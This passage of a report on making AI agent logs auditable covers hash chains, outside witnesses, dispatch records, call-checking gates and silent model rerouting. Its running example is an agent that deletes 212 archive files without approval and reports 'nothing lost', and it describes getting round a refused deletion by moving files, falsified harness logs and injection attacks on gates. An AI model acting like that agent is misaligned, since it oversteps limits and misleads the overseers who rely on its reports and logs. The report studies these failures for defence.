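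The disk agent could leave an equally misleading log. If the clean-up tool refuses to delete files from the archive folder, the agent could move them to the temporary folder and delete them there. The last entry alone would show a permitted deletion from a permitted folder. A reader would also need the entries for the refusal and the move to see what happened. Developers may see little reason to log a refused action because it does no damage itself, but here the refusal is the most important entry.

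When a check blocks an agent's email and a second version is approved, the agent may have removed the confidential details, or the second version may contain the same details in words that the check did not recognise. To tell which happened, an auditor needs both versions, the reason for the block and whatever the approver saw.

When one agent hands a task to another, it can become unclear who is responsible for the result. In another of the paper's examples, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, it shows that B made the call but not which agent assigned the task or how B came to use that add-on.

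One remedy is to pass an identifier along with the task, so that every participant's log refers to the same request. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which each participant generates its own records and passes on information that connects them. The draft, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, would have these records link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Participants from different companies would still need access to each other's logs, or someone they all trust to compare them.

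Nian and colleagues have also tried to reconstruct hand-overs without a log. Their method slightly alters the statistical pattern of each agent's text as the agent writes it, so that someone with the right key can detect the pattern later. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens, or word fragments, to the correct agent. With all agent identifiers removed, attribution at the level of whole agents was only about 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. Developers have to install the method in advance, and it can at best establish who wrote a passage, not whether anyone approved the deletion.

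### Evidence from open-source agents

Companies rarely publish their agents' logs, so it is hard to say how many agents keep adequate ones. Nian and colleagues approach the question by scanning six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, which both write software. They used Agent Audit, their research group's tool for finding security weaknesses in program code without running it. The scan produced 617 findings, 269 of them (44%) rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

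These figures are only indirect evidence about auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, because the scan counted security weaknesses rather than missing log fields. They argue that projects which neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the greater demands of an audit. That is plausible, but the connection is looser than they suggest. For example, a clean-up tool that deletes any path the model supplies is insecure but could still log every path accurately, while a secure tool might log nothing.

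It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real weaknesses. Only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automated sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those resulted from OpenClaw's deliberate design for plug-ins, so the rate may differ for the six projects, but it is still a reason not to treat 617 as a count of confirmed faults. The scan of the six projects covered no commercial products, which may have better logs that outsiders cannot see.

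Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, provides more direct evidence, although from only one open-source agent framework, ZeroClaw. Yu found no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. The framework had a module for human approval, but 16 of the 17 files that dealt with approval were outside it, scattered across the code for tools, security and messaging. To log every approval, a developer would have to find and change code in many places, and could easily miss one.

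ZeroClaw also had a standard way to report events, but 68 files bypassed it and wrote their own log messages. Yu counted files by searching the code for telltale terms, so the numbers are approximate. The paper proposes an audit trail that would record each tool call with its parameters and link it to the request that caused it. However, its code sample stores only the time, session, function name and phase of a normal call, so a developer who copied it unchanged would get entries without the parameters.

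### Two proposed formats

Developers can base a log on an existing format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one specifically for audits, with 12 mandatory fields in each record. Eight of them give the record's ID, the time, the agent, its version, the session, and the action's type, details and outcome. Another gives the "trust level", which is how thoroughly other systems have verified the agent's identity, and a tenth shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The last two link each record to the one before it, so that a reader can detect later changes.

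The draft handles refusals well, with "denied" as a permitted outcome and an optional field for the reason, such as a missing permission. If the agent decides to refer a matter to a person, the software must record that decision before the action takes place. A delegation record names the agent that receives a task.

The draft has no such place for human approval. None of its seven action types covers a person's consent, and the optional field for human intervention seems to be designed for cases where someone changes or overrides the agent's planned action. In Sharif's worked example, a record marked "approve" precedes a payment of £500, but it documents an automated decision with a stated confidence of 0.97. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record of the authorisation before any action that changes outside data, but a program can also give that authorisation. A log could therefore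 meet all the mandatory requirements without showing whether an agent followed the rule "deletion needs prior approval".

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for data about running software, which engineers use mainly to find faults and slow components. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover spans, which are records of single operations such as a call to a model or a tool. For invoking an agent, the conventions always require only the type of operation and the model's provider. They ask for the agent's name and version, the conversation and the model when that information is available, and recommend recording the number of tokens used. None of the required or recommended attributes for invoking an agent records an approval.

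| What an auditor needs | Sharif | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Mandatory | When available |
| Model | Optional | When available |
| Arguments of a tool call | Hash only | Details of calls possible |
| Refused action | Outcome "denied", with optional reasons | An error type if the operation fails |
| Human approval | No record type; optional field for overrides | No required or recommended attribute |
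| Hand-over to another agent | Delegation record | Span for invoking an agent |
| Full text of messages | Prohibited | Only if the developer opts in |

OpenTelemetry's format is also built for sampling, in which software keeps only some of its spans to save space. Keeping one run in a hundred is enough for an engineer to measure average response times, but it could discard the run an auditor needs, such as the one that deleted the archive. To use this data as an audit log, a company would have to turn off sampling for consequential actions and add its own field for approvals.

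Neither format is a finished standard. Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and the IETF listed the first version in March 2026 without assigning it to any of its publication streams. The August version is marked as work in progress and expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. It is also out of date on the AI Act, because it still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk logging duties, which the Omnibus postponed. The draft is not the only candidate, and the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting on the subject, lists a data model for records among the things still required.

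OpenTelemetry's agent conventions still had the status "Development" in August 2026, according to the software company TrueFoundry, but products already use them. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sets many of the attributes itself. The conventions are also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that details of tool calls were added only in version 1.38, so older monitoring software may not record them.

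### The cost of recording

A log takes little storage if it contains no message text. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need between 3.6 and 7.2 GB a year before compression, less than a fifth of the space the disk agent freed in one night. Full messages and tool results would take much more space and are harder to use. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry moved away from a separate event for every message because long conversations generated so many events that engineers struggled to search and connect them.

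A more serious problem is that logs can contain sensitive information. The path to a deleted file can contain an employee's name and the word "sick-leave". A command can include a password, and a database query can return thousands of customer records. If the log includes all this, anyone who breaks into it may obtain more data than the agent could reach in any single run. The log can also be used for surveillance. A manager could read an assistant agent's log to find out what an employee asked it late at night, or use approval times to rank engineers by speed.

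Nian and colleagues recognise that detailed logs can conflict with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect only the personal data they need. They argue that better design can reduce this conflict through selective recording, redaction, encryption and limits on access. Each method removes some information or restricts access to it, and they do not establish which would leave enough detail for an audit.

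Sharif's draft relies mainly on hashing. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The draft prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses hashes instead. If the company still has the original list of 212 files, an auditor can confirm that it matches the log. If the list is gone, the auditor knows that the agent called the clean-up tool but not what it deleted. Hashes also make retries harder to interpret, because changing one character in a command produces a completely different code. The auditor can see that the second command differed from the first, but not whether the agent fixed a typing error or chose another folder. Hashes don't fully protect privacy either, since someone could calculate the codes for every possible phone number and look for a match.

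Redaction removes sensitive parts of an entry and leaves the rest readable. This works well for passwords, which an auditor hardly ever needs, but removing file names from a record of deletions would be much more damaging. By the proposition on missing fields, deleting a field that a rule depends on has the same effect as never recording it. The draft's advice is to identify a human operator by a pseudonym or a role, but the choice affects what an auditor can find. An auditor can discover that one person approved 300 deletions in an hour if the log uses a consistent pseudonym, but not if every entry reads "engineer on call".

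Restricting access preserves the most evidence. Sharif allows a company to keep the raw data in a separate, protected system and link it to the log through each record's identifier. The full list of deleted files would still exist, but an outside auditor or a customer would have to ask the company for it, possibly during a dispute with the company. If a person exercises their right to erasure, the draft would replace the record's contents with a note of when and why they were deleted, so an auditor would know that something had been there but could no longer read it.

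Most companies can reasonably start with the rules they need to check, record the fields those rules require, and keep the full text of messages separately for a shorter time. This would have settled whether the disk agent had approval. It would be less help with a question nobody anticipated, such as whether a misleading sentence in an old maintenance guide led the agent to treat the archive as temporary files. If the company had already deleted the text the agent read, the log could show only that the agent had opened the guide.

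## How can a reader tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

The log entry in the previous section records that the agent deleted 212 files without requesting approval. An engineer who reads it six months later still has to decide whether to believe it. Somebody may have edited the entry after the logging software wrote it, or left out another entry, such as a second deletion at 03:00. The entry may also have been wrong from the start because the clean-up tool miscounted the files.

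*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that companies commonly make about their agents. The claim treats omissions, false entries and later edits as one problem, but a safeguard that exposes edits may do nothing about the other two. Zhao notes that financial auditors check separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the company recorded every event.

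### How a hash chain works

A hash chain exposes edits. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the code for entry i, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. The table shows a three-entry log of the disk clean-up, with invented codes of four characters instead of the 64 that SHA-256, a common hash function, gives. Someone later changes "approval not requested" to "approval given" in the second entry.

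| Entry | Code in the original log | Code recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disk alert at 92% received | a41c | a41c |
| 2. 212 files deleted, approval not requested | 7be0 | c208 |
| 3. Agent reports "40 GB freed, nothing lost" | 93d5 | 1f6a |

To check the log, a reader recalculates each code in order. The first matches, but the second comes out as c208 and the log contains 7be0, so the reader knows that something has changed there. If the editor has also replaced 7be0 with c208, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the software calculated 93d5 from 7be0. The editor can remove every mismatch only by recalculating all the codes from the edited entry to the end. That changes the last code, so anyone who kept a copy of 93d5 can still detect the edit.

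Sharif proposes a slightly different format, in which each record stores only the hash of the record before it. No record stores the last record's hash, so editing the last record doesn't break the chain. Only a signature or an outside copy would reveal the change.

### Why the agent must not hold the key

Anyone who can write to the log can edit an entry and then recalculate the hashes so that the chain still matches. A digital signature makes this harder. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and readers check the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. Some systems instead use a keyed hash, where the same secret key creates and checks each hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 tests that altered, deleted or reordered entries in a keyed chain, and the checking program detected every change. The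 tests covered only tampering by someone without the key, so they mainly show that the software worked as designed.

A signature shows only that someone with access to the key signed the entry. If the disk agent can use the key, then the agent, or an attacker who has taken control of it, can sign a replacement entry that passes every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, therefore keeps the log on a different machine and gives the agent's software no keys. Sharif's draft is less strict: its basic procedure signs records with the agent's own key, and for agents at higher trust levels it recommends but does not require a separate recorder with its own key.

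The machine that holds the key may itself be compromised. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this problem for ordinary computers long before AI agents, with a method that protects entries made before an attacker takes over the machine. Systems of this kind keep replacing the key with a new one that cannot be used to calculate the old one. If an attacker takes control at 03:00, they cannot alter the entry from 02:16 without detection, but entries made after 03:00 are not protected. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that changing the key does not by itself prevent someone from removing entries at the end of the log.

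Signing need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for their own tool, which checks calls against a company's rules and writes signed, chained records. A typical model response takes one to 30 seconds.

### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

Anyone who controls both the log and the key can remove entries and recalculate the chain. If they remove the second entry and recalculate the third from a41c, the log contains an alert followed by a report of success. Every link is valid, and nothing shows that the log once recorded a deletion between the two.

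Removing the latest entries is easier still, because it requires no recalculation. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a safety system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A reader therefore can't tell whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log.

Some actions may also never reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent records, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it protects only the events that reach the recorder.

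Zhao proves that stronger signatures cannot reveal that an action was left out of a log. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The signed log is the same in both cases, so no method that reads only this log can reliably tell whether every email had approval. The proof assumes that independent recorders are accurate and that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them.

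A second record can reveal discrepancies that checks on the log alone would miss. In an example invented by Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four. The comparison doesn't show why the counts differ. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao notes that one well-documented violation is enough to refute the claim that every email had approval, but confirming the claim requires evidence about every email.

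### What an outside witness adds

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. In the disk example, it would store "3 entries, 93d5". If someone later removes the deletion entry, the count no longer matches. If they insert another entry to restore the count, the hash still won't match. The witness needs only these two values, so the company does not have to disclose any file names.

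A witness protects log entries only after it has stored the log's values. Suppose it does this every hour. If someone removes the 02:16 entry at 02:30, the witness stores the shortened log's values at 03:00, and all later checks succeed. If someone removes the entry at 04:00, the next check reveals it. Entries made before the witness first stored values have the same limitation. A company that hires a witness in March can show that its January entries have not changed since March, but not that they were intact when the witness arrived.

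More frequent checks shorten the period in which a change can go unnoticed. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proposes a checkpoint after every iteration of the agent's loop, so that at most one iteration is unprotected. Sharif's draft provides for an overall hash only at the end of a session, in a closing record, and recommends storing this hash elsewhere. Each session has its own chain, so deleting a whole session breaks no link. A reader could detect the deletion only if the session's hash, or another trace of the session, existed elsewhere.

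Long logs need a more efficient structure than a simple chain. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, require an untrusted log-keeper to prove to auditors that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. They arrange the hashes in a tree, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs roughly 20 hashes instead of the entire log. *NovaFabric* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, uses similar trees across the internet.

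The witness must also be independent of the party that the reader distrusts. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool, explains that a company's own witness can reassure the company but does not give its customers the same assurance. The tool's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to sell a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But *BioFirewall* and *aiAuthZ* also argue for an outside reference, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that readers must still trust an operator who runs the log internally. A buyer should ask whether an outside witness is actually running, because a tool can support one without supplying it, as *BioFirewall* does.

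### When the entry was false from the start

A chain preserves whatever the recorder writes. If the clean-up tool deletes 230 files but reports 212, the chain will protect the incorrect count of 212. *AuditWeave* (2026), another tamper-evident logging system, states that it assumes the software recorded events honestly.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would reveal false records. They added one to the log written by the harness (their term for the scaffold) of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness falsify what it wrote. In 14 runs, it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. According to Zhao, a log kept outside the harness exposed the falsification in all 28.

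Records can be misleading even when nobody has altered them. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, exactly as released. When the model requested several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, 19 of 28 runs with one model had incomplete records that looked orderly. Across all the agents tested, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

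Careful reading is not a reliable way to detect changes to a log. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each and asked three language models whether the records were genuine. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers had chosen changes that were hard to spot, so cruder alterations might be easier to find.

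Comparing two independently written records worked far better. The researchers' test environment kept its own record of what passed between the harness and the model, and a program looked for events that appeared in only one of the two records. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The test used short coding tasks in an environment the researchers controlled, and a company with agents on many systems would find it harder to observe everything. Even so, the result is a strong reason to spend money on a second record before more elaborate signatures.

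### Where to put the recorder

With administrator rights, the disk agent could delete its own log by cleaning up too broadly, since old log files are an obvious target. If the agent can also change the recorder's program or settings, the recorder's later entries are only as trustworthy as the agent. Running the recorder on another machine avoids both problems, provided it receives each entry immediately and the agent has no right to change the recorder or its entries.

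Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept an append-only log, which accepts new entries and prevents changes to old ones, but an outsider would still have to trust the framework that wrote it. A language model made these assessments from the source code. A second model agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that met the standard.

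The recorder should sit at a point the agent must pass through to act. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of several agents, puts recorders at five such points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, changes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel, so if entry 18 follows entry 16, a reader knows that entry 17 is missing. The numbering reveals missing entries only on the channels the recorders cover. If the disk agent could delete files through a remote connection that bypassed the recorders, the numbering would show no gap.

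Even if an agent cannot reach the recorder, the supplier that runs the agent may still control it. If the supplier and a customer then disagree about a missing archive, the customer has to rely on the supplier's word. The customer's own storage system would be a better second source, provided it logs deletions and the agent has its own account.

### What can be recovered without a log

Sometimes there is no log to check. Kuan says that after an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. In a system of several agents, a report copied into an email may also have no record of which agent wrote which part.

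Implicit execution tracing, the method described earlier that hides a pattern in each agent's text, is designed for this second case. An auditor who holds every agent's key moves a 64-token window across the text, calculates which agent's pattern fits best at each position, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the marking method with alternatives. The method's token accuracy was 82% to 87%, two to seven percentage points higher than the best earlier marking method in each setting. Two language models that had to identify the authors from the text alone reached at most 32%.

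The much lower accuracy of about 22% to 24%, with all agent identifiers removed, comes from a harder test in which an evaluating model had to name the agent responsible for a failed task, not just the author of a passage. Even with the identifiers intact, the model was right only 33% to 54% of the time. An auditor who had lost the identifiers and relied on this method to assign blame would be wrong in about three out of four cases.

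The researchers also assumed that every agent would apply the pattern honestly, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text.

Even perfect attribution would cover only text. In the disk example, it could show that the operations agent wrote "40 GB freed, nothing lost", but not that a delete command ran or which files it removed, because the clean-up tool's actions carry no such pattern. To establish those facts, an auditor would need records from other systems, such as the storage server's logs or a backup that still lists the missing files.

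## How can dispatch decisions be audited?

The operations agent sent the disk alert to the clean-up tool instead of the on-call engineer, and the tool then carried out the deletion. A log entry for the deletion records only the result of this dispatch decision. To audit the decision itself, an auditor needs to know which options existed, how the software chose between them, and whether it would send the same alert to the same place again.

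### Rules, routers and language models

A fixed rule is the easiest dispatch method to audit. Suppose the rule sends every disk alert below 95% to the clean-up tool. An auditor who has the alert and the version of the rule used at the time can rerun the rule and get the same answer. This works only if the log contains every value the rule used. If the rule reads the disk's current usage instead of the figure in the alert, and usage falls from 92% to 84% overnight, a replay the next morning will test 84%.

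A trained router is a model that has learned from past examples where to send requests. It typically scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. An auditor who has the same input, settings and version of the router can recalculate the scores, apart from small rounding differences that matter only when two options are almost tied. But the operator may have retrained the router since, or a supplier may own it and not release old versions. The auditor then has only the scores that the software stored at the time.

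Many agents leave the choice to a language model, which takes in descriptions of the available tools or agents and generates a call to one of them. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and suppliers can change the models they host, so the same alert may go to a different tool next time. The software can record the model's input and output, but an auditor can't rely on being able to reproduce the choice. Repeating the request can still test the model's tendencies. If the model selects the clean-up tool in 83 of 100 repeats and the option of asking a person in the other 17, the auditor learns that the original choice of the clean-up tool was typical, but not what led to it in that instance.

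Some systems combine these methods. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a language model turns the user's task into a graph of the tools the task needs, the limits on their arguments and the order of the steps. Program code checks each call against the graph, and a language model examines only the calls that the code flags. The code always gives the same answer for the same graph, but the graph can vary, so the researchers extracted it three times per task and averaged the results. An auditor would therefore need the stored graph as well as the user's request. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls and checks them using 170 rules and a language model that judges ambiguous cases and can reuse earlier verdicts. The record of such a system should show whether a verdict came from a rule, a reused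 verdict or a new judgment.

### What a dispatch record holds

The table fills in a dispatch record for the disk alert, with invented details.

| Field | Disk example |
|---|---|
| Request | "Database server disk 92% full", received 02:13:40 UTC |
| Options available | Clean-up tool; add disk space; ask the engineer on call |
| Option chosen | Clean-up tool |
| Options rejected | Add disk space: no budget set. Ask the engineer: only for alerts of 95% or more |
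| Rule or model version | "Disk alerts below 95% are routine", version 7 |
| Permission relied on | The operations agent's account may call the clean-up tool |
| Human approval | Not requested |
| Outcome | 212 files deleted, 40 GB freed, alert cleared, nobody paged |

The record should list "ask a person" whenever that option was available. If the paging system was down that night, the option would be missing from the list, and the company should repair the paging system rather than change the rule. Without the list, an auditor can't tell whether the agent chose not to contact the engineer or had no way to.

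The amount of information the record can hold about a rejected option depends on the method of dispatch. For a fixed rule, the software can store the condition that excluded the option, and for a trained router it can store the score. If a language model made the choice, the software can confirm only which options it offered, and any reason the model gives for not asking the engineer is a self-report.

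Permission and approval need separate fields. The agent's account had technical permission to call the clean-up tool, but the company also required approval for each deletion, so a single field that read "authorised: yes" would hide the violation.

The dispatch record also shows that two of the company's rules conflict. Deletions need a person's approval, but version 7 of the routing rule keeps every disk alert below 95% away from people. From the deletion entry alone, the clean-up tool appears to be at fault because it deleted files without approval. Unless the company changes one of the two rules, the next alert will probably lead to another unapproved deletion.

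### Checking each call before it runs

A gate is software that examines each tool call before another program executes it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to review calls this way for agents that can take sensitive security actions. The gate should refuse unauthorised calls, pause ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and keep audit logs.

Aegis, the tool mentioned earlier with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, is a gate of this kind. According to Nian and colleagues, when the model requests a tool call, Aegis extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text nested inside other data, and scans it for signs of risk. It also tests the call against the company's rules, then returns "allow", "block" or "pending". Pending calls go to a human reviewer's dashboard. Under the rule "deletion needs prior approval", the disk agent's call would be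 pending, and the 212 files would stay in place until someone responded.

Aegis records the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and decision. It also records blocked calls, pending calls and approvals as separate events. An approval record does not show whether the reviewer examined the request carefully.

The reviewer may also be asleep at 02:14. OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means blocking the action when review is unavailable. Blocking is sensible for an irreversible deletion, but the disk may fill up in the meantime and stop the database. The company has to weigh these risks in advance, and its log should distinguish a refusal from a request that nobody answered.

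In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they had any effect. The attacks covered seven categories, including unauthorised tool use and data theft. It raised false alarms on six of 500 benign calls (1.2%). It delayed 99% of 1,000 consecutive calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

A false-alarm rate of 1.2% is low for a single call, but an agent that makes 60 harmless calls in a session has a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. The benign calls were also fairly easy cases, such as database queries, file reads and text processing. Legitimate deletions might cause more false alarms.

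The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gate that misses 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48. Even that calculation assumes the 48 are a random sample of the attacks the gate will face, but somebody chose them for a curated set. A real attacker can study the gate and keep changing the attack until it gets through.

Tests of single calls also miss attacks that consist of several harmless-looking steps, such as moving archived files to the temporary folder and deleting them there. The software in *AgentTrust* looks for seven kinds of multi-step attack, but the paper acknowledges that existing single-action tests cannot measure how much this helps. It can even be hard to tell which calls belong to an attack. In the study of intent graphs, some calls labelled malicious used the same function as a step in the user's own task.

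Results for other gates suggest that a company has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. The gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 277 of 280 attacks in its default setting and raised no false alarms on the legitimate cases. Its strictest setting blocked all 280 but raised false alarms on 36% of the legitimate cases. One of the three attacks missed in the default setting deleted a file from a temporary folder, which the gate's evaluator judged low-risk. A gate could make the same mistake with the disk agent's clean-up.

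*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports results for Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with patterns from past runs. On two public benchmarks, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful injections (attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads) and allowed 95.1% of benign runs. The three gates were tested too differently to be ranked, but a company that installs one should expect it to miss some attacks and interrupt some legitimate work.

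### Tracing an order to its origin

Suppose the operations agent had passed the clean-up to a second agent that specialises in storage. The delegation chain would run from the database team, which wrote the standing instruction, to the operations agent, the storage agent, the clean-up tool and the storage server. Each link may belong to a different company.

The last executor is easy to record because the gate or server receives its call directly, along with the account and arguments. The order originated earlier, perhaps on another company's computer, and the hand-over may contain only an instruction such as "free 40 GB on this server", with no mention of who wanted it. If both agents use the same account, the server's log will look the same whichever of them started the task. Aegis has the same limitation because it records the last executor and the session but not the full chain.

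If each of four hand-overs in a chain has a 90% chance of appearing in the log, the log will contain the whole chain only about 66% of the time. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of actions with a complete chain separately from the average length of chain an auditor can recover. A log that always captured four of the five links would score well on average length but contain no complete chains, and the missing link could be the person who gave the order.

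One proposed remedy is a signed token that states what an agent may do and on whose behalf. Nian and colleagues object that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not the rest of the run. For example, a valid token could prove that the database team allowed the storage agent to delete files, but not that the team wanted files deleted that night.

The logged origin of an instruction can also be wrong. If one agent serves several users and keeps a shared memory, material stored for one user can affect another user's task even if nobody is attacking the system. The log would list the user whose task was running, although the instruction came from someone else's task. To find the mistake, an auditor would need a record of which memory entries or files the agent read before it acted.

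### Rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex

Companies that run language models also dispatch requests between models, so a user may select one model and receive an answer from another.

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, users complained that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn off the switching and that it was not clear when it happened.

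In response, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The Decoder noted that these topics were broader than the acute distress in the first announcement.

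Asking ChatGPT "which model are you?" is a poor substitute for a label on each answer. The user first has to suspect that the model has changed. And because the router treats each message separately, the question could go to a different model from the one that wrote the answer in doubt.

In February 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex had a similar experience. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* had warned that automated monitors might affect developers who did security work, but did not say that another model might answer. On 12 February, a user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it was slower and felt different. He turned on detailed logging and found that the responses came from GPT-5.2, as he reported in *Ask HN* (2026).

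OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that classifiers sent requests they considered high-risk to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cyber capabilities, and that the classifiers could flag legitimate work by mistake. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of the Codex command-line program notified users of the switch, but the company promised notices in its other Codex products within days. Users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

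The checks initially applied to accounts rather than individual requests, though OpenAI planned to change this in most cases. A harmless request could therefore go to the weaker model because of something the user had done earlier. An auditor would need the account's history as well as the request to explain that decision.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead displays a message in Codex when a request needs extra safety checks, and may offer the user a retry on a faster but less capable model. The company says Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", a promise that covers only that control. In the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, OpenAI can return an error with the code "cyber_policy" instead. The error may interrupt an agent halfway through a task, but the agent's log can include the reason it stopped.

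### Anthropic's fallback models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with visible switching built in. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) showed developers how to detect a blocked request and send it to the less capable Opus 4.8.

However, one safeguard was hidden. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the model's system card said that Claude would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without notifying the user. On 11 June, Willison reported that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

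Anthropic chose a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, which means a visible one takes longer to make robust. A hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false positives. This reasoning is partly sound when applied to attackers, but it doesn't account for legitimate researchers whose requests the classifier flags by mistake. They might abandon a sound method after seeing poor results, without knowing that the safeguard caused those results.

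Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its apps now display a notice when the model changes and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. The fallback model depends on the subject and is currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Developers who use the API receive a refusal for a blocked request unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

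The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the model reads. An agent that opened a file containing attack code could switch models mid-task, so its log needs to record the model used at every step, not just once per run. Testing is affected too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead.

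Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers, describes a record that covers much of what an auditor needs. A fallback block names the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal, such as "cyber". A separate list contains every attempt. But after a fallback, the API may send later messages in the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. The answers to those messages have no fallback block because no model declined the messages, so a company that searches its logs only for fallback blocks will miss them. To find them, it also has to check the list of attempts and the name of the model that answered.

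A company that asks for fuller logs can accidentally trigger a refusal. One of Anthropic's classifiers blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning, including instructions to keep a running log of it in the output. Developers can still ask for a short explanation or a summary of the actions the model took.

Developers who let Anthropic choose the fallback cannot look up the routing for each model in advance, because Anthropic does not publish it. The record shows which model answered, but its documented fields do not include the classifier's version, score or threshold. If the classifier flags a harmless request about server logs as "cyber", the developer can see the label but cannot tell how close the request came to passing.

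## When is a classification decision inspectable?

A label such as "cyber" or "routine" is hard to dispute on its own. An outsider can test how inspectable a classification decision is by trying to do four things: retrieve the input, the category definitions, the classifier's version, the score and the threshold; rerun the decision and compare the labels; change one feature of the input and see whether the label changes; and contest the result, which works only if somebody has the authority to correct it.

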